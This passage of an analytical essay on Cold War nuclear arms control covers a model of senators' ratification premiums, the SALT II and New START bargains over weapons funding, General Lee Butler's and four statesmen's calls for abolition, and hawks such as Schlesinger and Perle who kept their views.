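(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the share of national resources that his country spends on its military, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much he cares about relative strength. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the benefit of being strong. Hawks have a higher *g*.

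If both countries now spend 20 per cent, a politician with a *g* of 0.8 is content to stay there. A dove with a *g* of 0.45 would rather spend 10 per cent, even if the rival cut nothing. The dove would sign a treaty whether or not he expected the rival to keep it, so senators learn nothing from his signature about whether the treaty is safe.

An expert senator who is more hawkish than his colleagues can tell them whether a treaty is safe, and he can demand concessions from the president for doing so. The "ratification premium" of the article's title is the extra he demands from a dovish president. Kreps and colleagues argue that concessions need not ruin the endorsement, as they seemed to in the bomber example, because the expert would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Other senators can therefore judge the treaty by the size of the concessions.

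That works in the model, but real senators would have to know how many concessions on weapons programmes a safe treaty should require, which is a lot to expect. Those concessions also include whatever the opposition party demands for letting the president have a success. The paper acknowledges that this partisan motive and sincere hawkishness produce identical behaviour in its model.

They tested the theory on two pairs of treaties, using archives, interviews and estimates of each senator's ideology. In each pair, a Republican president and a Democratic one sought approval for similar agreements. Four cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The Democrats also came second both times, when relations with Moscow were worse.

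The first pair was SALT I and SALT II. Nixon made his concessions mostly to his own officials. Carter satisfied the Joint Chiefs, then faced further demands from Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators followed on military matters. In August 1979 Nunn and two colleagues asked for real increases in defence spending of 4 to 5 per cent, when Carter had planned 3. Carter had refused in public, but he partly agreed in October, and on 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 per cent. Two weeks later the Soviets invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on the treaty after having agreed to most of the spending Nunn wanted.

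Kreps and colleagues think Carter nearly won ratification of SALT II in exchange for weapons programmes. They quote the scholar Dan Caldwell, who believed the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August. That timing doesn't quite fit their theory, because Carter had not yet made his concessions to Nunn. Either senators expected him to make them eventually, or the treaty could have passed with fewer concessions.

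### New START and the $85 billion

The second pair shows the contrast best. In 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. It added no new verification system, and Senator John Kerry called it as "flimsy" a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but the Senate approved it 95 to 0.

Barack Obama's New START, signed in 2010, lowered the warhead limit to 1,550 and added new inspections. By some measures it cut less than Bush's treaty, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Obama's officials expected the Senate to approve it easily. But Obama had said he wanted a world without nuclear weapons, and Senator Jeff Sessions argued that people who believed this would not be effective negotiators. Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia gave senators a better reason for doubt.

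Obama needed at least nine Republican votes. Republicans left the bargaining to Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had long opposed arms control treaties, and administration officials contacted him at least thirty times. Kyl wanted money to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Obama promised $80 billion when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added another $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years.

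Kyl withdrew his support that same month. Obama kept the offer open and gained another endorser, Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who was also more conservative than the senators whose votes would decide the outcome. Obama wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not limit American missile defences. Former secretaries of state who had served the last five Republican presidents publicly endorsed the treaty, among them Kissinger and George Shultz, who had joined a 2007 appeal for a world free of nuclear weapons.

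On 22 December the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it and Kyl voted against. The New York Times noted that no Russian-American arms control treaty had ever won approval with so many votes against it.

Kyl may have thought the treaty was unsafe whatever Obama offered, or he may have wanted to deny Obama a victory. His case shows that this kind of bargain is risky for a president, because a senator can demand more after the president has signed the treaty and still vote no after receiving what he asked for. The money still helped because other Republicans also cared about modernisation, and Obama had learned roughly what they wanted by negotiating with Kyl.

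### Did the treaties restrain anything?

Critics say these bargains produce more weapons in the name of restraint. Three senators made this complaint to Carter in March 1979, urging him not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up the arms it did not cover.

There is a lot of evidence on their side. According to the National Security Archive, the 1963 treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The Joint Chiefs also gave up little that they wanted. The treaty put the very largest weapons out of reach, but the Chiefs admitted in their August statement that they had never thought it important to have them. In 1972 Nixon didn't seek a ban on MIRVs, partly because the Chiefs would not support one, so both sides remained free to put more warheads on the missiles they had agreed to limit. In the model, a committed dove can even end up with higher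 total military spending than a moderate one, because he has to offer more weapons programmes to win support for a more ambitious treaty.

The usual reply is that the treaties would have failed without the payments. How convincing this is depends on how close the vote was.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Votes needed | Supporters who would have had to switch to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | 80–19 | 66 | 15 |
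| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 88–2 | 60 | 29 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 7 |

The argument that the treaties needed these deals to pass is weak for the 1972 agreements. In January 1972, months before Laird and the Chiefs made their last-minute demand, the White House was already hearing that no more than twenty senators would vote against. Nixon was trading weapons programmes he had wanted all along for a larger majority than he needed. The argument is more plausible for the test ban, because open opposition from the Joint Chiefs could well have turned fifteen senators against it, enough to defeat it. It is strongest for New START, which would have failed if seven senators had switched sides, and Republicans had spent months making their votes conditional on weapons funding.

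Some of the spending would have gone ahead even if the treaties had failed. Obama accepted that the arsenal needed some modernisation, although he said $80 billion was more than he would have chosen. If the Senate had rejected New START, it might still have insisted on the new weapons, and Russia would have had no limit to observe. Someone who wanted fewer weapons could reasonably have accepted the deal in 2010 for these reasons.

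The deal looks worse over a longer period. New START took effect in February 2011, and the two governments extended it for five years in 2021, the only extension it allowed. On-site inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though his government said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. Its limits lasted fifteen years, while the submarines, missiles and bombers in the modernisation programme are meant to serve for several decades.

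## Retired commanders and statesmen who called for abolition

In January 1991 General Lee Butler became the last head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and he then led its successor, Strategic Command. He cut weapons programmes in his own command without asking for anything in return, unlike the senators who bargained over treaties, who usually wanted new weapons in exchange for their votes. He retired in February 1994, and in December 1996 he publicly called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Ten years later four Cold War statesmen, including Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, endorsed the same goal in the Wall Street Journal.

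Butler turned against much of the arsenal while he still commanded it. Some writers say all these men developed moral objections when they retired, but that is only partly true of him.

### What Butler saw in Omaha

Butler joined the Air Force in 1961 and spent most of his career in nuclear work, flying bombers and later helping to make policy. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he recalled doubts that "progressively deepened" over those years. He couldn't tell whether they were sound or he simply knew too little. Even in Washington jobs that were supposed to direct the SIOP, he had never seen the whole plan, and he knew nothing about how the missile submarines operated.

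At SAC headquarters in Omaha, Butler took part in a monthly drill called a Missile Threat Conference, which could start at any hour. He had to answer his telephone within three rings, the same rule McNamara described. Someone playing the president then told him that the country was under attack and asked what he recommended. A real president would have had about ten minutes to understand the situation, hear the options and decide, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation that reported on Butler's memoir in 2016. Butler had to be ready to recommend an attack that would kill 250 million people, and he said he never reconciled that duty with his beliefs.

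The war plan had 12,500 targets, and Butler decided to study every one. This took three years, but within three months he had concluded that the plan was "grotesque and irresponsible" and that only the Soviet plan could possibly be as bad. If both sides carried out their plans, some 20,000 warheads would explode within about sixteen hours. The planners had calculated only the blast damage, leaving out fire and radiation, so Butler believed that nobody in either country understood what such a war would do.

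Franklin Miller, a Pentagon civilian who wrote a chapter of Butler's memoir, found many of the same faults. In 1962, McNamara had wanted to give the president a way to spare Soviet cities. Miller discovered that almost three decades later, the planners in Omaha were still aiming so many weapons in and around cities that no president could have spared the cities. They also planned to send NATO aircraft to bomb targets that American missiles would already have destroyed. The planners had kept all this from the civilians who were meant to supervise them.

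Miller got several of these faults corrected, and he still favours a substantial arsenal. He believes that the prospect of massive devastation stops a nuclear war from starting. Butler, who counts him as a close friend, came to think that the theory of deterrence was unrealistic. Close contact with the war plan can therefore explain why Butler thought the plan was indefensible, since Miller agreed with much of that criticism, but not why Butler went on to reject deterrence.

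### What he changed in uniform

Butler was arguing for cuts before he took over SAC. In 1989, when he directed strategic plans for the Joint Staff, officials from the Energy Department, which makes American warheads, proposed doubling their production capacity. Butler told them that the military would cut its requirements by half, and the meeting ended in silence. After taking command of SAC, he summoned the leaders of Boeing, Lockheed and other contractors and told them that the nuclear weapons business had to shrink.

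By his own account, Butler cancelled every strategic modernisation programme under his authority, worth $40 billion in all. He advised President George H. W. Bush to take the bombers off nuclear alert for the first time in thirty years and to retire older missiles early, and Bush did both. Butler also cut the list of targets from 12,500 to 3,000 and recommended closing Strategic Air Command.

Butler gave up his own command's new weapons and then the command itself. Few other converts gave up as much while they still had power.

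He could have made all these changes without rejecting deterrence, though, because the Soviet Union dissolved during his first year in the job and much of the target list lost its purpose. Bush and his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, approved the reorganisation, and neither became an abolitionist.

Butler's turn to abolition is harder to date. In *Statement by US General Butler 12/4/96*, Butler (1996) said that his years in command let him see "for the first time" the prospect of a world free from the threat of nuclear war, and that this hope turned "over time" into a conviction that such a world must have no nuclear weapons. In his *Reflects* account, he went further and said that if he had stayed longer he would have worked to reduce the targets to zero. The more cautious 1996 statement is probably the better guide, since McNamara and Nitze both remembered themselves as closer to their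 final views than the records suggest.

### What changed after he left

Butler took a job with a private company in Omaha and did not expect to campaign for anything. In 1996 he said he had left the service confident that the government was committed to eliminating nuclear weapons and had the will to do it. Within a year, he recalled, events had "radicalized" him. France resumed nuclear testing, and American officials began to justify nuclear weapons as a defence against "rogue nations".

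He also objected to the Clinton administration's Nuclear Posture Review, which kept large forces as a hedge in case Russia became hostile again. William Perry, the defence secretary who oversaw that review, himself called for abolition in 2007.

Butler was already horrified by the war plan and wanted deep cuts before he retired. His forecast changed afterwards. He had thought the country was on its way to eliminating its nuclear weapons without his help, and he decided to speak out when he saw that it wasn't. He may also have become firmer about abolition itself, but the only evidence for that is his own description of a slow change.

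On 4 December 1996 Butler appeared at the National Press Club in Washington with Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces from 1969 to 1974. Their joint statement was milder than Butler's speech. In it they asked the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals step by step, take weapons off alert and store the warheads separately, while "exploring the feasibility" of eliminating them. They admitted that nobody could say whether or when elimination would be feasible.

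The next day 61 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries issued their own statement. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Pro-Nuclear-Weapon-Abolition statements by Retired Generals & Admirals* (1996) lists 19 Americans and 18 Russians among them. They wanted the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads each, and then to negotiate cuts down to the hundreds with the other nuclear states. Abolition would need worldwide inspection and an agreed procedure for using force to stop states that cheated. They set no timetable, because they didn't think the nuclear powers would accept one.

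General Charles Horner, one of the signatories, had commanded American nuclear missile forces. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *New Allies in the Bid To Ban Nuclear Arms*, that nuclear weapons were "losing their utility at a rapid rate", and he also called them immoral. Nitze was moving towards both arguments at the time.

The statements caused enough controversy that the U.S. Senate held a hearing on nuclear deterrence in 1997 (*Senate Hearing 105-159*). An obvious objection is that a government shouldn't adopt abolition as a goal if the generals couldn't say whether it was possible. They answered that the early steps were worth taking anyway, and that the decades needed to complete them would leave time to solve the rest. This is a good argument for the early steps but a weaker one for making abolition the goal.

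Butler made a more ambitious argument in a second Press Club speech, just over a year later, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation has published. He said that deterrence depended on understanding an enemy whom the Americans hardly knew, and that countries can recover from losing a conventional war but not from a nuclear war. He also argued that a force large enough to retaliate after the worst possible surprise attack looks, to a suspicious rival, large enough to strike first, so each side keeps adding weapons. McNamara had warned of a similar cycle in 1967, but he thought assured destruction could stop it. Butler, who had spent his career writing requirements for new weapons, concluded that deterrence had never set any limits.

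He granted that nuclear weapons had made the superpowers very cautious with each other, but objected that each addition to the arsenals increased the harm a mistake would do. Nobody can settle that argument by measurement, and the 61 officers acknowledged this when they wrote that the number of wars nuclear weapons had prevented "cannot be determined".

### Four statesmen and Reykjavik

In 2006 Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell held a conference at Stanford University's Hoover Institution to mark twenty years since Reagan and Gorbachev's summit at Reykjavik. It led to an article that Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published in the Wall Street Journal on 4 January 2007. *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reprints it with three later articles.

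The four still believed that nuclear weapons had been essential to keeping the peace during the Cold War, but they argued that the world had changed since. New nuclear states lacked the decades of experience that Washington and Moscow had in building safeguards against accidents and unauthorised launches. More nuclear powers would also mean more pairs of enemies and more chances for deterrence to fail, and deterrence would not work against terrorists with a bomb. North Korea had just tested a weapon, and Iran was refusing to stop enriching uranium. They concluded that relying on nuclear weapons was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective".

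This position was easier for a hawk to adopt than that of Butler, who had told the Press Club that his generation's faith in nuclear weapons served the country "extremely ill" even while the Soviet Union existed.

The article set demanding conditions. Nitze had been willing to disarm alone in 1999, but the four wanted all the nuclear states to take part in a joint enterprise that would proceed in stages. The stages included:

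- longer warning times, to reduce the risk of an accidental launch
- substantial cuts by every nuclear state
- the elimination of short-range weapons designed for forward deployment
- American ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear tests
- tight security for bomb materials everywhere, and an end to making them for weapons
- international control of uranium enrichment
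- more work on resolving the regional conflicts that lead countries to seek the bomb.

The article gave no date for reaching zero. It argued that other countries would not see the steps as fair without the goal, or the goal as realistic without the steps.

The four men came to support abolition by different routes. Shultz's views had changed the least, because he had been in the room at Reykjavik. David Cortright, a scholar of peace movements, writes that Shultz wanted to finish what Reagan and Gorbachev had begun. But Shultz had also helped to end the talks. The columnist James Carroll, drawing on Shultz's memoir, recounts in Common Dreams (2007) that Reagan passed Shultz a note asking whether it was wrong to refuse limits on missile defence, and Shultz whispered that Reagan was right to refuse.

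Perry's views changed much more. As a Pentagon official under Carter, he helped launch the B-2 bomber, get the Trident submarine programme back on track and put cruise missiles on the B-52. Cortright says Perry realised at the end of the Cold War that the remaining arsenals were a liability, and then came to support disarmament because he worried about proliferation and terrorism. The timing is a little awkward, because the 1994 review that Butler disliked came after the Cold War, when Perry ran the Pentagon. Either his view was still forming then, or he didn't think he could act on it there.

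Nunn at the time called the near-agreement at Reykjavik an "embarrassing example of American ineptitude". After the Soviet collapse, he and Senator Richard Lugar gave their names to programmes that helped secure former Soviet weapons and materials, and he later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on the same problem. Someone worried mainly about a bomb being stolen would see every stockpile as a place it could be stolen from.

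Kissinger, who later wrote about the dangers of AI, is the hardest to explain. His 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* made an influential case that nuclear weapons could serve policy, and Carroll partly blamed it for other countries' desire to own them. The joint article treated deterrence as a calculation that two experienced powers could manage but many new ones could not, so he could sign it and keep most of his earlier reasoning, including what he had written about the Soviet Union.

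Other elder statesmen had called for disarmament and got little response. In *Disarmament Redux*, Scoblic (2008) contrasts the reception of Nitze's 1999 article with the reception of this one, whose signatories had the respect of both parties. Robbins, in *Thinking the Unthinkable*, recalls that James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had accused Reagan of "casual utopianism" at Reykjavik, a charge that would be hard to make against Kissinger. By January 2008 the four had general support from fourteen more former secretaries of state, defence secretaries and national security advisers, including McNamara, Colin Powell and Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird.

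### Brown and Deutch's reply

Harold Brown was not on the list. On 19 November 2007, he and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, replied in the same newspaper. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal* quotes their main points to dispute them.

They argued that pursuing abolition would put at risk the value that nuclear weapons still had "through deterrence" for American security and international stability. They also denied that it would slow proliferation. Countries seek the bomb for their own security, they wrote, and an American promise to disarm in the distant future does not directly affect that choice. They accepted that the United States could safely cut its stockpile of more than 8,000 weapons to the lowest number deterrence required, which was probably much smaller.

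Brown and Deutch's point about proliferation was central, because the four wanted to set the goal of abolition largely to win other countries' help against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Federation replied with an example. If the United States, Russia and China had all decided to eliminate their arsenals, and China then told North Korea that nuclear weapons were unacceptable, the advice would surely carry more weight coming from a country that had just disarmed. But this example assumes that the great powers have already done the hard part. Brown and Deutch were talking about a declaration of intent, and the example doesn't show that one would change anybody's mind.

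The rebuttal is stronger on terrorism. Brown and Deutch had said nothing the United States did with its own nuclear forces would influence a terrorist group. But a group would most likely get a bomb by stealing one, or the materials for one, from a country's weapons programme, so the size and security of national arsenals matter. This supports guarding and shrinking stockpiles, but Brown and Deutch could accept that without agreeing to abolition.

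The rebuttal also argues that "deterrence" can justify almost any number of weapons unless someone says who is to be deterred from doing what. It suggests that ten or twenty would be enough for the disputes countries had at the time. Defenders of the arsenal usually pointed to the historical record instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ghost Dance at the Apocalypse*, a February 2007 editorial against the four, observed that Washington and Moscow had treated each other with extreme caution through 45 years of rivalry.

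The two sides were closer in practice than their headlines suggested. Both wanted large cuts, and the four never asked the United States to disarm while others stayed armed. The sides disagreed about whether announcing the goal of zero would help or do harm.

### After Prague

The four still supported abolition in their later articles, but they wrote increasingly about the steps that had to come first. In January 2008 they compared abolition to the top of a mountain that nobody could yet see, and asked Washington and Moscow for practical measures such as discarding the remaining Cold War plans for massive attacks. Their January 2010 article, "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent", drew on the work of a commission that Perry had led with Schlesinger. It called for more money for the American weapons laboratories, a request similar to one the Joint Chiefs had made in 1963.

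In March 2011 they listed events that nuclear weapons had failed to prevent, from the Korean War to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and argued for deterrence that did not rely mainly on nuclear threats. They also conceded that American and Russian cuts had an "inherent limit" if other countries built up their own arsenals. This was consistent with their goal, which had depended on other countries from the start, but opponents of abolition could easily quote it in their favor.

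For a while, the four men had President Barack Obama's support. He had spoken in Berlin in the summer of 2008 of seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and he backed their initiative after his election, according to *A Joint Enterprise* (Andreasen, 2009). In Prague in April 2009, he committed the United States to seeking "the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons". He met the four in the Oval Office in May, and in September they attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on disarmament.

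The main result was New START, which came with $85 billion for modernisation. Obama never got the Senate to approve the test ban treaty. By 2016 the stockpile had fallen to 4,571 warheads, but Hans Kristensen, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, found that it had shrunk less under Obama than under any other president since the Cold War. The defence secretary, Ashton Carter, had endorsed the four men's 2008 article, but the Pentagon was planning new submarines, bombers, land-based missiles and cruise missiles at a cost of $350 billion to $450 billion over ten years.

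Nikolić Hughes and Kuznick (2026), in *Speaking Out on the Insanity of Nuclear Weapons*, put the cost of nuclear modernisation at close to $2 trillion. They wrote as New START was expiring. Vladimir Putin had offered to extend the treaty for another year, and they found that Ed Markey was the only one of the hundred senators who had publicly urged President Trump to accept.

### Retirement syndrome

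Carroll saw the 2007 article as the latest example of "retirement syndrome", the psychiatrist Lifton's term for people criticising a policy they made once they are no longer responsible for it. The phrase normally refers to the stress of giving up work. Carroll's examples included McNamara, Nitze, Butler and President Eisenhower, who presided over the growth of the "military-industrial complex" for eight years and warned of it as he left office. A later article on Common Dreams uses the same term and asks why nobody hears such criticism from people still in their jobs.

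The name describes a pattern without explaining it. At least three mechanisms could produce it.

The simplest explanation for why commanders call for abolition only after retiring is that a serving officer who attacks the government's policy will lose the job. If that is right, they should already have had doubts in office. Butler did, but he had also voiced them while serving, telling contractors, weapons scientists and the president that the force should shrink. Retiring freed him to campaign and to say that the whole enterprise was wrong.

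Loss of institutional loyalty would have a deeper effect, because it changes what a person believes. Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, argued that nuclear strategists develop a "nuclear weapons self", a partly separate self that does their work and protects them from guilt by attaching their conscience to their duty to the weapons. Colleagues sustain it through unexamined assumptions that members must hold to seem credible. Lifton took the idea from his research on Nazi doctors, though he said he wasn't equating the two groups. If he is right, these assumptions should weaken in someone who leaves the group.

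Butler's language fits this well. He described a nuclear "priesthood" with its own catechism and called himself one of its most avid believers. The timing fits less well, because he lost much of his faith while he was still in Omaha with a staff of 6,000 around him. He also remained loyal to the people he had served with after he retired. He worried publicly about seeming to belittle them, and he later wrote that he had lost "innumerable friends" over his stand.

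Concern for reputation could also move a retired official, particularly an old one. Lifton wrote that a president leaving office at an advanced age has only "God and history" left as constituencies. He was describing Reagan, but the remark also fits Nitze at 92, and it would help explain Nitze's and McNamara's selective memories. It doesn't fit Butler well, because he was 57 in 1996 and was risking his standing among the people who knew him best. The explanation is also hard to test, because an old man who sincerely fears nuclear war will behave much like one who is concerned about his reputation.

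If leaving office were what changed people's minds, they might be expected to turn at a similar interval after leaving. They didn't.

| Person | Left last senior post | Public call for abolition | Years out of office | Years since the Soviet collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1994 | 1996 | 3 | 5 |
| Nitze | 1989 | 1999 | 10 | 8 |
| Perry | 1997 | 2007 | 10 | 15 |
| Nunn | 1997 | 2007 | 10 | 15 |
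| Shultz | 1989 | 2007 | 18 | 15 |
| Kissinger | 1977 | 2007 | 30 | 15 |

Kissinger had been free to speak for thirty years, and Perry for ten, when they signed the same article. Retirement allowed them to sign it but can't explain the timing, which North Korea's nuclear test three months earlier and Shultz's conference explain better. By signing together, two Republicans and two Democrats also gave each other political cover that Nitze, writing alone, had lacked.

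### Was it just the end of the Cold War?

All six men in the table also spoke after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Butler said that he saw deterrence differently "in an age of deliverance" from the tensions of the Cold War, and the 61 officers wrote that the end of the Cold War had made abolition possible. Perhaps these men called for abolition because their enemy had disappeared, and just happened to be retired by then.

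Calls for abolition came mostly from people who had both retired and seen the Soviet Union collapse. Where only one of these causes was present, the result was more limited. McNamara had long left government by 1982, but the Cold War was at its height, and his criticism of nuclear policy stopped well short of abolition. Bush and Cheney were in office when the Cold War ended, and they made deep cuts but kept deterrence, as Perry did in 1994. Reagan is the major exception, because he called for abolition while he was president and the Cold War was still going on.

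Brown and Deutch showed that having both was not enough. The 19 American signatories were a very small share of the country's retired generals and admirals.

The end of the Cold War may have helped turn these men toward abolition, but it doesn't fully explain their views, because Perry and Butler still supported abolition after Russia became hostile again. In 2008 the four wrote that the United States and Russia no longer saw each other as enemies, which soon stopped being true. Perry said in 2014 that he feared a new nuclear arms race had already begun, and he went on campaigning against nuclear weapons. In his memoir Butler called Putin "thuggish", blamed Washington for some of the damage to relations, and said he had no regrets about his stand. Both men saw a more dangerous Russia as a further reason to get rid of the weapons.

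Neither of them had to act on that view, however. In a conversation published in 2022, Carroll and Lifton discussed why nearly all the people who look after nuclear weapons end up maintaining the system, even though they know better than anyone how fragile it is. Carroll suggested that the dangers of giving up the weapons seem closer to these people than the danger of keeping them. An official dealing with Putin this year can see what might go wrong without a deterrent, while the catastrophe Butler feared may not come for decades, if it comes at all.

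## Hawks who did not turn, and what the comparison shows

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, knew the American plan for nuclear war well enough to help brief the president on it in 1983. He left the Pentagon in 1987, lived for another eighteen years and never joined the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. In 1996 he co-wrote a book of imaginary future wars to warn that the United States was cutting its forces too far.

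Edward Teller, Richard Perle and James Schlesinger also had inside knowledge of nuclear weapons and policy, and they had plenty of time afterwards to speak freely. If a frightening briefing or retirement were enough to turn a hawk toward restraint, some of them should have turned too.

### What they held to the end

Teller, a physicist, was the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb. He testified against the test ban in 1963, urged Reagan to pursue missile defence, and still believed in a strong arsenal when he died in 2003. He had thought about what the weapons would do. In July 1945 he wrote to a fellow physicist, Leo Szilard, that the things they were working on were so terrible that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. The next year he favoured international control of atomic energy, but he later gave up that idea, so his views moved away from restraint.

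*INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*, a folder of White House papers in the Reagan Library, contains a hint that Moscow's acceptance of the zero option troubled Weinberger. On 20 November an aide, Rhett Dawson, reported that Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official, had sensed "a growing uneasiness" in Weinberger about the last stage of the negotiations. Gaffney expected Weinberger to argue at a meeting that day for going slowly. This evidence is thin because it is second-hand and Gaffney had just resigned after disagreeing with his superiors.

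Schlesinger is the most useful of the four because his career was so much like Kissinger's. Both men served Nixon and Ford, Schlesinger as head of the CIA and then as defence secretary. Both had been out of government for thirty years when they took opposite positions on abolition, which Kissinger endorsed in 2007 and Schlesinger rejected in 2009. By then both had seen the Soviet Union collapse and North Korea test a nuclear bomb.

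Schlesinger told the Wall Street Journal that "nuclear weapons are used every day", by which he meant that they deter enemies and reassure the allies the United States protects. RealClearWorld reprinted the interview as *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2009). Outside the Beltway's *No "No Nukes"* quotes him as saying that the United States would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". He blamed the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons on American utopianism and parochialism, and compared it to the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the interwar treaty that renounced war.

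Nitze thought nuclear weapons were nearly useless because no sane president would fire one. But if they prevent attacks just by existing, as Schlesinger argued, they can be useful without being fired. His claim is hard to check, because no attack occurs whether the weapons prevented one or nobody was planning one.

Schlesinger accepted limits on the arsenal. He worked with Perry on the commission whose advice the 2007 authors later used, and in 2010 he told senators that the United States was obliged to ratify New START. Kissinger wrote that he and his co-authors "continue to affirm the importance of adequate deterrent forces". He explained in *Our Nuclear Nightmare* that they had been thinking about how, after a nuclear disaster, people would ask what could have prevented it and how to make sure it never happened again. The two men largely agreed on policy for the next decade but disagreed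 about whether zero nuclear weapons was a sensible goal.

### Perle and the INF Treaty

Perle ran arms control policy at the Pentagon from 1981 until June 1987. His view of democracies gave him a reason to oppose treaties even when both sides kept them. In a 1983 Newsweek article quoted in American Foreign Relations, he argued that democracies make sacrifices for defence only when they feel in danger. Every time Washington seemed to be cooperating with Moscow, he wrote, "we diminish the sense of apprehension". The Joint Chiefs had worried about the same thing in 1963. A record of Soviet compliance will not win over someone who believes this, because people are most likely to relax when a treaty works.

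Perle also could not follow Reagan's route to abolition, which depended on a missile shield. He told WGBH that a perfect defence might never be achieved.

Perle nevertheless promised the White House that he would support the INF Treaty. On 18 November 1987, three weeks before Reagan and Gorbachev signed it, he telephoned Dawson to say that he might not be able to keep the promise. He complained that an "almost frantic negotiating climate" was leading the Americans to give way on verification, the most important issue. He also wanted the White House to save Gaffney's nomination to succeed him. Dawson told his boss that the nomination was the real purpose of the call. "This is vintage Perle," he wrote, though he added that he took Perle's analysis seriously.

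Gaffney resigned the next day, and Dawson predicted that Perle would join him in opposing the treaty. Dawson was roughly right. Early in 1988 Gaffney and Perle published an article-by-article critique and asked the Senate to amend the text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Flawed, Former Pentagon Aides Say*. They said the Soviets could hide enough SS-20 missiles to hit every critical military target in Europe, either by retiring some before inspections began or by building parts in factories nobody would monitor. The administration replied that its intelligence agencies and inspectors would catch such cheating. Nitze, for whom Perle had once worked, was by then defending the treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and one report of the hearings was headlined *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*.

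Perle's objections were specific and may well have been sincere. But before the treaty was finished, he had said that any agreement "must" cover two shorter-range Soviet missiles, the SS-22 and SS-23. The final treaty eliminated both, and he still wanted changes. A hawk's published conditions therefore don't reliably predict what will satisfy him. Perle had still not become a supporter of disarmament by June 2009, when he and Senator Jon Kyl argued in the Wall Street Journal against the idea that American cuts would persuade other countries to give up the bomb.

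He backed the treaty in principle, then tried to tighten it in ways that could have forced Washington to renegotiate, so calling him "unmoved" is too simple.

### Retired commanders on the other side

General Bernard Rogers wanted the Senate to reject the treaty. He had commanded NATO's forces, as Butler's ally Andrew Goodpaster had before him. While still in command, Rogers said it would be "mad" to accept the zero option because the Soviets had more conventional, chemical and short-range nuclear weapons. The Spectator's *The Danger of Arms Control* quoted him with approval.

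Rogers said much the same thing after he retired, in a speech on the day Harold Brown testified for ratifying the INF Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Defense Chief Brown Supports INF Treaty* reported both. Rogers feared that the treaty would put Western Europe on a "slippery slope of denuclearization" and so make a conventional war there less risky for Moscow. McNamara had wanted NATO to rely less on nuclear threats, but Rogers thought it had no alternative to them.

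Former officials speak more freely whichever way they lean, but people apply the term "retirement syndrome" only to those who lean towards disarmament. After retiring, Rogers could campaign against a treaty that the president had signed, and Perle could attack terms that he would have had to defend at the Pentagon.

### How little experts revise

Five cases can't show how often hawks keep their views. Philip Tetlock's research on expert judgement comes closer. From the late 1980s he asked specialists to forecast political events, such as the fate of the Soviet Union, and went back to them once the outcomes were known. Those who had been 80 per cent confident were right only about half the time.

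Many of them then defended the theory behind their mistaken forecasts. Some said that what they predicted had almost happened, and others said that it would happen later or that they had made the right sort of mistake. Hawks can easily use this last defence. Someone who overrated Soviet strength can reasonably say that underrating it would have been worse, because the two errors have very different consequences. But hawks can use the same defence after every failed forecast, so no failure ever has to count against the policy.

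Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. Before the event, each expert estimated how likely it was if his own theory was correct and how likely it was if a rival theory was correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then shows how much he should change his mind.

Take an invented strategist in October 1989 who is 80 per cent sure that Moscow gives ground only to superior force. If he is right, he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Soviet troops will step in when East Germans challenge their government. On the rival view, that Soviet leaders have lost the will to hold their empire, he puts the chance at 30 per cent. The Berlin Wall opens and the troops stay in barracks. He had given that outcome a 10 per cent chance on his own theory and a 70 per cent chance on the rival one, so his confidence in his theory should now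 be

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

The expert's confidence in his theory should fall by 44 points, from 80 to 36 per cent. Tetlock found that when events surprised "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, they moved about 59 per cent of the distance that the rule required. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, moved about 19 per cent, and in some of the exercises they moved the wrong way. Collins gives these figures in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. In the example, a typical fox would end up 54 per cent sure of his theory and a typical hedgehog 72 per cent sure. The hedgehog would still think his theory was much the better one, even though it had just failed badly. Nitze reacted to the events of 1989 in much the same way.

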